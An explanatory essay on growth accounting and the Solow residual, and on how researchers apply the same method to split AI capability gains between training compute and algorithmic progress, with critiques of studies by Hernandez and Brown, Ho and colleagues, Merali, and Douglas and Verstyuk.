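# Growth accounting and total factor productivity as a template for attributing AI progress

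## What is growth accounting, and what does its residual measure?

Growth accounting divides the growth of an output into contributions from each measured input and a remainder. The output is usually a country's real gross domestic product (GDP), and the inputs are labour and capital (the buildings, machines, software and other lasting assets that firms use in production). The remainder is called total factor productivity (TFP), or the Solow residual after the American economist Robert Solow, who gave the method its modern form in 1957. Economists use the split to judge how much of a country's growth came from working and investing more, and how much from getting more out of each hour and each machine.

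To apply growth accounting to AI, researchers take the improvement in models over some period, subtract the part attributable to growth in computing power, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists have argued since the 1950s about what the residual contains, and much of that argument also applies to algorithmic progress.

### The growth equation

Growth accounting developed from the national accounts. In any year, the value of what an economy produces equals the income of those who produce it, or pY = wL + rK, where Y is the quantity of output and p its price, L is hours of work and w the wage, and K is the stock of capital and r the yearly cost of using one unit of it. Measuring growth requires writing this equation in the prices of a fixed year, but the two sides are then no longer equal if efficiency changes. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) gives a simple example in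 which output doubles while labour and capital stay the same, so the left side doubles and the right side is unchanged. To restore the balance, the right side must be multiplied by the ratio of output to total input.

Economists were already computing such ratios in the 1940s. They had no firm rule for which inputs to count or how to weight them. Solow got the rule by starting from a production function, a formula for how much output an economy obtains from given inputs:

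Y = A · F(K, L)

Here F describes how capital and labour combine, and A multiplies the result. When K or L grows, the economy moves along the function. When A grows, the whole function shifts upward and the same inputs yield more. Writing every change as a growth rate gives

growth of Y = growth of A + (elasticity of capital × growth of K) + (elasticity of labour × growth of L)

An elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the others held fixed. Nobody observes elasticities directly, and the core of Solow's method is inferring them from market prices.

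Consider a firm that sells in a competitive market and spends 70 cents of every dollar of revenue on wages. One percent more labour would cost it 0.7 percent of its revenue. If the extra labour raised output by more than 0.7 percent, the firm would gain by hiring and would go on hiring; if it raised output by less, the firm would cut back. The firm settles where the two are equal, and at that point the elasticity of labour is 0.7, which is also labour's share of income. In symbols, a competitive firm pays a wage equal to the value of what the last hour produces, w = p × ∂Y/∂L, and multiplying both sides by L/pY turns the left side into labour's income share and the right side into its elasticity. The same reasoning applies to capital. Substituting the shares gives the equation on which the rest of the subject rests:

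growth of Y = growth of A + (capital share × growth of K) + (labour share × growth of L)

The national accounts supply every term in the equation except the growth of A, which can be found by subtraction. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent with a share of 0.3, and labour by 1 percent with a share of 0.7. Capital contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points and labour contributes 0.7. Together they account for 1.9 points of output growth, leaving a residual of 1.1 points.

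Under constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output, the two elasticities add up to one. Competitive payments to labour and capital then use up all revenue, so a statistician who knows the wage bill can treat the rest as capital's share. Hulten points out that this shortcut requires constant returns but the derivation itself does not. An independent estimate of what capital costs could replace the shortcut.

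The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official figures, runs the same calculation every year. According to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent in 2025, capital input by 2.7 percent and labour input by 1.1 percent. Weighted by their shares of total cost, the two inputs together grew by 1.7 percent, which leaves TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding.

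### What Solow and Abramovitz found

Solow's 1957 article applied the equation to the United States from 1909 to 1949. He measured output and capital per hour of labour. Under constant returns, output per hour grows at the growth rate of A plus capital's share times the growth rate of capital per hour, so he needed only yearly series for output per hour, capital per hour and capital's share of income. He wanted to count only the capital in use, but no such series existed, so he reduced the measured stock each year by the unemployment rate, on the rough assumption that machines stood idle in the same proportion as workers.

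Output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that about seven eighths of the increase came out as "technical change in the broadest sense" and only one eighth as growth in capital per hour. If output per hour was 100 in 1909, the additional capital alone would have raised it to about 112 by 1949, but it reached 200. Solow called the result startling. He had expected investment to matter more, and his discomfort was one reason he later built a model in which new technology enters production only through newly made equipment.

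Solomon Fabricant, at the National Bureau of Economic Research, had reached a similar split for a slightly earlier period with less theory behind it. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) found an even more lopsided one over a longer span, comparing the decade 1869–78 with the decade 1944–53. Net national product per head roughly quadrupled between them, while hours worked per head fell to 94 percent of their earlier level and capital per head about tripled. Moses Abramovitz weighted labour and capital three to one, close to their shares of income, and found that total input per head had risen by only 14 percent when he used the prices of the 1920s as weights, or by 44 percent when he used the 1870s as the base. The remaining growth implied a rise in productivity of about 250 percent on the first calculation and 175 percent on the second.

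Abramovitz wrote that, since economists knew little about why productivity rises, its importance could be taken as "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth". The residual is still described this way, and the description fits the arithmetic, because growth accounting measures the contributions of the listed inputs and has no separate measurement of technology with which to check what remains.

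Later figures support his view. In the official US data that Hulten reproduces, TFP in private business grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. Capital services grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, and labour input grew faster in the second. The entire slowdown therefore appears in the residual, and the accounts don't explain it. Hulten judged in 2001 that the cause was still unsettled despite a great deal of research.

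One way to reduce the ignorance is to break up the residual. Edward Denison spent much of his career doing this, and Solow quotes his estimates for the growth of US business output from 1929 to 1982, which averaged 3.1 percent a year. Denison credited about a quarter of that growth to more labour of constant education, 16 percent to better-educated workers, 12 percent to capital, 11 percent to the movement of resources into more productive uses (workers leaving low-productivity farming, for example), 11 percent to economies of scale and 34 percent to the growth of knowledge. These add up to 109 percent because miscellaneous drags on growth offset the other nine. Capital's contribution is almost exactly what Solow had found. Technology in the narrow sense is still the largest single item, but at about a third of growth it is much smaller than an undivided residual would suggest. Some of the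 estimates are also less certain than others, and Solow thought the figure for economies of scale "a very insecure imputation".

### What the residual rests on

Solow's residual equals the shift in technology only if inputs are measured correctly, income shares equal elasticities, and technical change is neutral, meaning that it raises output by the same factor whatever the mix or scale of inputs. This also assumes that a single production function describes a whole economy. When a condition fails, the calculation still produces a residual, but it includes the error.

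Errors in measuring inputs change the residual. If capital in the worked example had actually grown by 6 percent instead of the measured 4, correcting the figure would raise its contribution to 1.8 points and lower the residual from 1.1 percent to 0.5, with no change in the economy itself. Abramovitz concluded that his own method probably understated the growth of inputs and overstated that of productivity. Fewer teenagers and old men were working by the 1950s, so the average hour came from a more productive person, and the usual definition of capital left out spending on health, education, training and research, which raises future output. He still expected "a huge area to be explained" to remain after any correction.

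Statisticians have since made several of these corrections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now adjusts labour input for the age, education and sex of the workforce, and that adjustment accounts for 0.4 percentage points of growth in output per hour in 2025. Without it, TFP growth that year would have been about 1.2 percent instead of 0.8. The agency also treats research and development and software as capital, so spending that Abramovitz's generation left in the residual now counts as an input. Together with artistic originals such as films and books, these assets supplied 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input in 2024.

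The size of the residual therefore depends on which inputs are counted, which is why the name "total factor productivity" has critics. Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, prefers "multifactor productivity", a term the Bureau of Labor Statistics used for many years, because "total" implies that every relevant kind of capital and labour has been counted. The dependence on inputs also explains why the residual differs from technical change even in principle. The shift term A picks up improvements that cost nothing, which economists call "manna from heaven". If a firm pays researchers to invent a better process, their wages and laboratories are already counted as inputs, so only the gain beyond their cost should reach the residual. Conversely, a reorganisation of work or a change in how hard people work changes A without any new technology.

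The second condition fails when firms have market power. Suppose a firm charges 20 percent more than the cost of producing one more unit, and wages take 60 percent of its revenue. Its true elasticity of labour is then 0.72, because the wage bill has to be compared with output valued at that cost, not at the higher price. If the firm takes on 10 percent more labour to meet higher demand, output rises by about 7.2 percent. Growth accounting attributes 6 points of that to labour, and the remaining 1.2 points look like technical progress. Hall, an economist at Stanford, used this reasoning to test the assumptions. If they hold, a shift in demand for a product should leave the residual in that industry unchanged. He found that the residual did change in a great many industries, and attributed this chiefly to market power and increasing returns to scale. In Hulten's view the index-number method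 cannot avoid this problem, because it uses prices to measure the slopes of the production function instead of estimating the function.

The alternative is to estimate the production function, which requires more assumptions about its form. Hulten describes a 1981 study by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri of the US electrical machinery industry, where the residual grew by 1.99 percent a year from 1960 to 1980. They attributed 35 percent of that growth to technical innovation, 42 percent to economies of scale and 21 percent to the costs of adjusting inputs, with 2 percent left unexplained. At least in this industry, treating the whole residual as technical change would have overstated technical change almost threefold.

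Technical change is not always neutral. It may make machines more productive without doing the same for workers, or the reverse. Economists call such change biased, and write the production function as Y = F(aK, bL), where a and b represent the separate improvements to capital and labour. Hulten shows that the residual then equals the capital share times the growth of a plus the labour share times the growth of b. Suppose only machines improve, by 3 percent a year. With a capital share of 0.3, the residual is 0.9 percent. If the share rises to 0.4, the residual becomes 1.2 percent, so measured productivity growth speeds up even though machines are still improving at 3 percent a year. The residual still correctly measures growth in output per unit of input, but it no longer measures the pace of technical change. To recover that pace, one needs to know which input the technology improves. If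 all the improvement goes to labour, dividing the residual by labour's share is enough. The 1.1 percent in the worked example would then mean that labour had become about 1.6 percent more effective.

The dispute over the aggregate production function goes deepest, and it remains open. Aggregation theory shows that such a function exists only under very restrictive conditions. Hulten accepts this, and describes them as essentially requiring every plant and firm to have the same production function up to a constant multiplier. Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, press a different objection. The accounting identity is true by definition. Rewriting it in growth rates, with output valued in constant prices, gives

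growth of Y = labour share × (growth of w + growth of L) + capital share × (growth of r + growth of K)

The residual left after subtracting the input terms equals the share-weighted growth of wages and of the return to capital. This result requires no assumption about technology, competition or returns to scale. Economists commonly defend aggregate production functions by noting that they fit the data well and yield elasticities close to income shares. Felipe and McCombie argue that the accounting identity would produce these results anyway, so they are not evidence of an underlying technology. They add that a true production function relates physical quantities, whereas the data measure output and capital in money.

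Hulten derives the same equation but draws the opposite conclusion. If competition holds, greater efficiency must show up as higher pay for labour and capital, so the residual can also be calculated from prices, which is useful in countries whose price data are better than their quantity data. The choice between the two readings depends on whether there is reason, apart from a good fit, to believe that markets pay inputs what they contribute. Felipe and McCombie argue persuasively that a good fit cannot supply that reason. On their argument, the residual still summarises the accounts but cannot automatically be taken to measure technology. Solow himself wanted the figures used modestly, as pointing to "a qualitative truth" and perhaps to orders of magnitude.

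### The corresponding terms in AI

In studies of AI, the best-measured input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The output, instead of GDP, is a measure of capability such as the model's loss, which is its average error when predicting text it has not seen, or its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as training compute, data and model size grow. Researchers obtain it by training many models of different sizes with the same method and fitting a curve to the results. In a common form, the error above some floor falls by a constant percentage each time compute doubles. The slope of that curve is an elasticity. Compute earns no income from a benchmark score, so researchers weight it by this slope instead of an income share. They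 usually express the progress that compute doesn't explain as if it were additional compute, and call the combined quantity effective compute.

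## How does algorithmic progress come to be measured as a residual?

When researchers apply the growth equation to AI, capability replaces output, training compute replaces capital, and algorithmic efficiency replaces TFP. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles if new methods let a lab match an old model with half the compute. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali gave consultants, data analysts and managers one of thirteen language models and measured how much faster they worked with newer ones. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8 percent, and Merali attributed 56 percent of the gain to growth in training compute and 44 percent to algorithmic progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) takes an economic model of how research raises TFP and applies it to computer chess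 and other software.

| Growth accounting | Studies of AI | How researchers obtain the AI term |
|---|---|---|
| Output, Y | Capability, C | Loss on unseen text, a benchmark score, or the length of task a model can finish |
| Capital, K | Training compute, T | Count of FLOP in the training run |
| Labour, L | No counterpart in the basic formula | Not measured |
| TFP, A | Algorithmic efficiency, A | Subtraction |
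| Capital's share of income | Elasticity of capability with respect to compute | Slope of a scaling law |

Training compute, T, is an unusual kind of capital. It is measured in operations rather than chips, so a faster chip counts as more input. A training run uses each operation only once, so T is closer to the services that machines provide in a year than to the stock of machines.

### The effective-compute formula

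Most studies assume that capability depends on compute and algorithms only through their product:

C = f(A·T)

Here f is an increasing function that is the same for every model and date, and A·T is effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, uses this quantity and measures A in "effective FLOP per FLOP". A is meaningful only as a comparison between methods, so researchers set it to 1 for some older method, the reference algorithm. If a later method has an A of 3, one of its operations does the work of three under the reference algorithm.

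The formula agrees with the definition of algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that reaching a certain score takes X units of effective compute. The training compute needed is then X/A, so doubling A halves it. On a graph of capability against compute, a better method moves the whole curve to the left. Epoch AI uses such a graph in a 2026 newsletter essay but warns that it oversimplifies, because the old and new curves need not be parallel.

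Writing the formula in growth rates gives

growth of C = ε × (growth of A + growth of T)

where ε is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute. Solving for the unknown term gives the AI version of Solow's subtraction:

growth of A = (growth of C ÷ ε) − growth of T

The term in brackets is the compute-equivalent growth in capability, meaning the growth in compute that would have produced the same improvement with unchanged methods. Subtracting the actual growth in compute leaves algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this equation to the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people.

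Solow's A multiplies output, whereas the A in this formula multiplies an input. Dividing by ε accounts for this difference by converting a gain in capability into an amount of compute, much as dividing Solow's residual by labour's share converts it into a rate of improvement in labour.

Unlike GDP, capability has no natural unit, so its growth rate depends on the scale used to record it. Dividing by the elasticity also removes this dependence. If a researcher squared every score, the growth rate of C and the elasticity would both double, and their ratio would stay the same. The residual in units of compute is therefore the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, provided that the researcher measures growth and elasticity on the same scale.

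### A worked example

Suppose a lab trains a new model with 5 times the compute of its previous one. With the old recipe, the lab would have needed 15 times the previous model's compute to match the new model's performance. Effective compute has risen 15-fold and training compute 5-fold, so algorithmic efficiency has risen 15 ÷ 5 = 3-fold. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe over the old one.

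Because the two factors multiply, dividing credit between them requires logarithms. The natural logarithm of 15 is 2.71, the sum of 1.61 for the 5-fold rise in compute and 1.10 for the 3-fold rise in efficiency. Compute therefore accounts for 1.61 ÷ 2.71, or 59 percent, of the growth in effective compute, and algorithms account for 41 percent. Growth accounting works the same way, since a growth rate is a change in a logarithm. The percentages also apply to capability if each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount on the scale used to measure capability.

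The lab can get the 5-fold increase in compute from its own records, but usually nobody has trained the old recipe with 15 times the compute. Researchers therefore infer the 15-fold figure from a curve, and any error in the curve ends up in the residual. If the true figure were 10, the algorithmic gain would be 2-fold instead of 3-fold, and its share would fall from 41 to 30 percent.

### Holding capability fixed

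One way to avoid needing the curve is to compare models that reach the same capability. C then has zero growth, so the elasticity drops out and A grows at the rate that the compute needed falls. If an old model and a new one reach the same score, f(A₁T₁) = f(A₂T₂), so A₂/A₁ = T₁/T₂.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used this method at OpenAI. Their target was AlexNet's performance. AlexNet is the 2012 image classifier that began the wave of interest in neural networks, and its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1 percent of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs, mostly from public code with few changes, until each reached that accuracy. They calculated each design's compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one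 pass through the data, and the number of passes.

By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in the cost of computing hardware, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years. The method also separates each design's savings into fewer passes through the data and fewer operations per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but more than twice as many operations per pass, so its total compute was 4.3 times lower. EfficientNet, the best design in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the operations per pass.

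Hernandez and Brown then multiplied their result by an earlier estimate that compute in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance had risen 25-fold by 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, a figure they considered speculative. On a log scale, as in the worked example, algorithms account for about a fifth of that growth.

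The 44-fold figure depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. They also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of later models by a factor of 2 to 4 with little effect on their final accuracy.

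A more serious limitation is that measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed target misses the gain from reaching it for the first time. No earlier system had performed as well as AlexNet, so nobody can observe how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the reductions in compute they measured, so their figure might be far too low.

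The estimate also depends on the performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes progress look slow, but it may need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that estimates made this way could vary about tenfold with the target. Hernandez and Brown had found nearly the same halving time, 17 months, with a harder target, but they tested only two levels. If C = f(A·T) held exactly, every target would give the same estimate, so a large spread would be a reason to doubt the formula as well as the measurement.

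### Fitting loss, compute and time together

The other main method estimates the whole relationship from many models at once, as economists do when they estimate a production function instead of reading elasticities from prices. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law for language models that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022:

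L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and P, Q, α and β are constants. The second term is the error from a model that is too small, and the third is the error from too little data.

To bring in algorithmic progress, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the date of publication:

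effective N = N × e^(n·t)  and  effective D = D × e^(d·t)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and n and d are yearly rates of progress. A model published later performs like a larger model trained on more text. Training compute for these models is roughly 6·N·D, so algorithmic progress alone makes effective compute grow at the rate n + d. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 0.69/(n + d) years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

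The data were published results on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 themselves. About 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the loss, publication date, parameter count and data size that the equation requires. They kept at most three models from any paper to prevent a few papers from dominating the result. They fitted around 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omitted E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data, and explained about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out results.

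In that version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval from about 1.8-fold to more than 6-fold. Even with more than 200 models, the rate was uncertain by a factor of more than three.

The estimate is a residual because the equation contains no measurement of algorithms. Models of different sizes from similar dates show how loss depends on N and D, and any remaining improvement over time counts as algorithmic progress. The effects of size and date are hard to separate because, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, labs increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so the data contain few old models trained with large amounts of compute. A single time trend also treats every lab as equally advanced on any given date, which can bias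 the estimate.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but no two models in the dataset differ by even 10,000-fold. The figure could still be right, because early researchers did not train the enormous old-style models needed to check it. Like the 15-fold increase in the worked example, it describes training runs that nobody carried out.

Both estimates are now dated. Hernandez and Brown's data end in 2019 and cover image classifiers. The language-model data end in 2023 and cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the post-training that later produced reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the pre-training loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is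 about 2.5-fold a year, close to the older rate for language models. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all of training, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Where the weights come from

Unless capability is held fixed, the residual depends on the slope of the scaling law, which serves as the weight on compute. The residual therefore depends on how researchers estimate that slope.

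Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show the steps clearly. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that it rises with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × log T + b

The slope k is the weight on compute, and b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Estimating k within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, which come in several sizes built with the same methods, gives an average of 0.168. With k fixed, b for every other model is the remainder after subtracting compute's contribution. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and undoing the logarithm gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the same capability required about 6 times less compute each year.

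The result is very sensitive to k. The three LLaMA generations gave slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply yearly gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. A lower slope attributes less of the same improvement to compute and more to algorithms, and the exponential magnifies the difference. Whitfill and colleagues had the same difficulty with task length. Using an elasticity of about 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, they estimated a gain of 3.5-fold a year, but their confidence interval ran from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

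These weights are better founded than Solow's in one respect. They come from something close to an experiment, in which the recipe stays the same while compute changes, so they don't depend on assuming competitive markets. Felipe and McCombie's objection that an accounting identity guarantees a good fit doesn't apply either, because loss and the number of operations are physical quantities, not sums of money, and no identity links them. A scaling law that fits well is therefore evidence about the technology.

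The weakness is that the weight comes from so few training recipes. The national accounts provide a new income share every year, whereas the AI studies apply a slope from two or three model families to every lab over several years. Even within a family, the comparison may be imperfect. Meta trained each size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the larger versions did not get the extra data that a lab would normally provide. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, a single slope fitted their data better, but task length still grew somewhat more slowly at the largest sizes. If the elasticity falls as compute grows, assuming a constant one overstates compute's contribution at the top of the range.

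In Solow's equation, one percent more A raises output by one percent, while one percent more capital raises it by only about 0.3 percent. In C = f(A·T), A and T enter as a product, so capability has the same elasticity with respect to each. Cunningham and colleagues cannot measure the response of capability to algorithms directly, so they use this equality to infer it from studies of compute. They note that the equality requires efficiency gains to be the same at every scale, which the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contradict.

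### What the inputs leave out

Labour is the largest input in a national economy, but the effective-compute formula has no term for it. In the earlier example, leaving out labour would have raised the residual from 1.1 points to 1.8.

Researchers improve the training recipe but, unlike workers in production, do not take part in the training run itself, so their work enters through A. The official US figures count research spending as an input, but studies of AI leave everything that spending produced in the residual.

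T leaves out researchers' pay and the compute used outside final training runs, and both are large. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a lab doubles its staff and its experiments and finds better methods as a result, the formula shows a rise in algorithmic efficiency with no rise in any input.

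Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by adding a second production function, in which research effort produces improvements in A. This effort has three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with the research. They weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, reasoning that a lab minimising its costs will spend on each in proportion to its elasticity. This applies Solow's method of taking weights from expenditure to the production of A, where the inputs have prices. Much of the data is still missing, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much labs spend running AI for their own research.

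### Neutral or compute-augmenting progress

The formula describes progress as compute-augmenting, meaning that better methods have the same effect as giving the lab more compute. This corresponds to the capital-augmenting change in Y = F(aK, bL). Neutral change would instead multiply capability directly, as A multiplies output in Solow's equation. With one input and a power law, we cannot tell the two apart from the data.

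A power law is a function in which output is proportional to the input raised to a fixed exponent, here called γ. The two kinds of progress can then be written as

compute-augmenting: C = (A·T)^γ
neutral: C = B·T^γ

Multiplying out the first line gives A^γ·T^γ, which is the second line with B = A^γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a new method cuts the compute needed for any capability to a quarter, so A rises 4-fold. This doubles capability at every level of compute, so the change can equally be described as a 2-fold rise in B. On log-log axes, a power law is a straight line, and moving a sloping line left gives the same picture as moving it up.

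Both descriptions give the same log shares, so the split between compute and algorithms is the same. Their predictions differ if the line bends, for example if capability levels off at high compute and further doublings add little. A compute-augmenting improvement would then also add little at high compute, because it works like an increase in compute, while a neutral one would still raise capability by the same factor as elsewhere. Past data that lie along a straight line are consistent with either outcome.

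A second input can also help distinguish neutral progress, which would help both inputs, from biased progress, which would favour one. Erdil and Besiroglu studied image classifiers using separate terms for compute and for the number of training images, each with its own yearly rate of improvement. The rate for compute was clearly positive, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every nine months. The rate for data was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that progress in computer vision had mostly been compute-augmenting.

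Their conclusion depends partly on the equation they chose. With only 124 models, they could not get stable estimates of the effect of data without adding prior assumptions about the size of the coefficients. Economists know a general form of this problem. A 1978 theorem shows that, even with two inputs, economy-wide data cannot be used to determine both the bias of technical change and how easily one input substitutes for the other, unless the researcher assumes something about the form of the production function.

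## What do studies that apply growth accounting to AI find?

Most of the estimates described so far measure capability by a model's loss or benchmark score. Three recent studies apply growth accounting to outputs closer to those economists usually study: the time professionals take over a task, the research that the AI field produces, and the output of the AI sector in the national accounts. The share of progress that compute doesn't explain ranges from zero to about two thirds across these studies.

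### Time saved by professionals

For the trial with consultants, data analysts and managers, Merali recruited over 500 people, mostly through the online research platform Prolific, after screening out about 90 percent of applicants. The tasks, which included analysing a website test and choosing a steel supplier, took about 26 minutes on average. Participants worked either unaided or with one of thirteen models, chosen at random. They earned $15, and another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7, so they had a reason to work both quickly and well.

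Random assignment makes the effect of having AI at all easy to measure. People with a model earned 81 percent more base pay per minute than people without one. Separating the effect of compute from that of algorithms is harder, because Merali could not randomise the two independently. Each model has its own training compute and release date, and newer models were usually trained with more compute.

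Merali ran two regressions. One relates the logarithm of the time taken to the model's release date, counted in months from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Each month lowers the logarithm by 0.0069, which makes 0.083 over a year, or roughly 8.3 percent. The other relates the same logarithm to training compute and leaves out the date. Ten times more compute lowers it by 0.0608. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year across these models, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so compute accounts for 0.79 × 0.0608 = 0.048, or 4.8 percent a year. The subtraction is then

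8.3 − 4.8 = 3.5 percent a year

Merali calls the 3.5 percent "effectively the Solow residual of AI production" and says it includes better model designs, more efficient software and users' learning.

By these figures, compute accounts for 58 percent of the gain and the residual for 42 percent, the same split as in Merali's discussion section. The abstract gives 56 and 44 percent. The difference may come from the control variables. Without controls for the workers' backgrounds, the date regression has a coefficient of 0.0071, which gives a compute share of 56 percent.

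This difference is tiny compared with the statistical uncertainty. The compute coefficient has a standard error of 0.0593, almost as large as the coefficient, and a p-value of about 0.31. If compute had no effect, chance would still produce a coefficient at least this far from zero about 31 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for compute's yearly contribution runs from 14 percent less time to 4 percent more. The data are therefore consistent with compute explaining all of the 8.3 percent or none of it. Merali acknowledges some uncertainty in the split, but reporting the shares to two digits implies far more precision than the trial can support.

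The compute regression also picks up progress that merely coincided with growth in compute, and a larger trial would not fix this second problem. Suppose that compute and algorithms each save 4 percent a year. If every lab had raised compute by the same factor every year, a model's release date could be calculated exactly from its compute, and a regression on compute alone would attribute the full 8 percent to compute. In practice, models released at the same time differ in compute, so the compute coefficient includes only a fraction of the algorithmic gain. If compute departs from its trend at random, that fraction equals the square of the correlation between log compute and release date. With a correlation of 0.8, compute would appear to save 6.6 percent a year and algorithms only 1.4 percent.

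The usual remedy is to put compute and date into the same regression. Merali announces such a regression, but it appears in none of the thirty results tables. With thirteen models and such an imprecise coefficient, it would probably not have settled Merali's split, but it would have shown how uncertain the split was. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates the effects of compute and date together, along with an effect for each company. The slopes that Ho and colleagues took from the LLaMA families avoid the problem.

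Another flaw has the opposite effect. The date regression covers 470 people, including the control group, which Merali enters at month zero, as if working unaided were the same as using a model from November 2022. The compute regression covers only 316 people, all of whom used AI. Only the 8.3 percent can therefore include some of the gain from having any model, and that gain would be counted in the residual.

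On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, grades rose by about 0.38 points for each year of model release date when the control group was included. Among people who used AI, grades did not rise with compute, so the same subtraction would attribute more than 100 percent of the improvement in quality to algorithms. The rise probably reflects the gap between people without AI, who averaged 3.52 out of 7, and people with AI, who averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had.

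The split in time savings is also unstable. Calculated separately for each kind of task, compute accounts for 38 percent of the yearly gain on analysis and writing, and more than 100 percent on tasks that needed outside tools. In an earlier experiment with 300 translators, Merali found that ten times more compute made them 12.3 percent faster, about twice the later estimate. At that rate, compute growth alone would have saved the consultants, analysts and managers more time each year than they actually saved.

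### Papers, patents and benchmarks

Merali's calculation leaves out the researchers who develop the models. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include them, using a standard form of the production function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labour. K is the US stock of computing power in operations per second. Douglas and Verstyuk calculate it by dividing each year's investment in computers by the price of computing power, adding up the results across years and subtracting depreciation. Nearly all the growth in K comes from falling prices. L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts employed. Douglas and Verstyuk try several separate measures of Y: yearly AI papers, yearly AI patents, the best results on a language benchmark and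 an image benchmark, the ratings of chess programs, and their own index, which draws on 8,858 combinations of task and dataset.

These studies set α equal to capital's share of income, as Solow did. In the American research and development services industry, payroll made up about 80 percent of value added in 2017, which leaves about 0.20 for capital. Capital's share for the whole economy is about 0.45.

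This value of α explains a ratio in the data. Computing power doubled about every two years, while papers and patents doubled about every ten, a ratio of 5 to 1. With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so output doubles only after K has doubled five times (1 ÷ α), which takes ten years. Since α comes from payroll data and not from these series, the match is some evidence for the model.

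The simple version of the argument works only if the number of researchers stays constant. If it grew by 3 percent a year, labour would add 2.4 points to yearly growth and output would double in about seven and a half years. The fitted curves do use the actual numbers of researchers. The value of α is more doubtful, because it comes from a single year and from an industry that covers all kinds of research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives direct estimates for deep learning. For image classification, the elasticities are 0.11 to 0.14 for compute and 0.25 to 0.35 for researchers' skills, which puts capital's share near 30 percent. The share for object detection is about ten points higher. With α at 0.3, papers and patents should have doubled in less than seven years. Douglas and Verstyuk instead suspect that their α is too high, because their method counts everything except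 payroll, including energy, as capital.

They also compare α with the slopes of scaling laws, which lie between 0.05 and 0.15 in most of the studies they cite, and take the similarity as further support. The comparison is loose, as they partly concede, because α describes a whole field whose methods keep changing.

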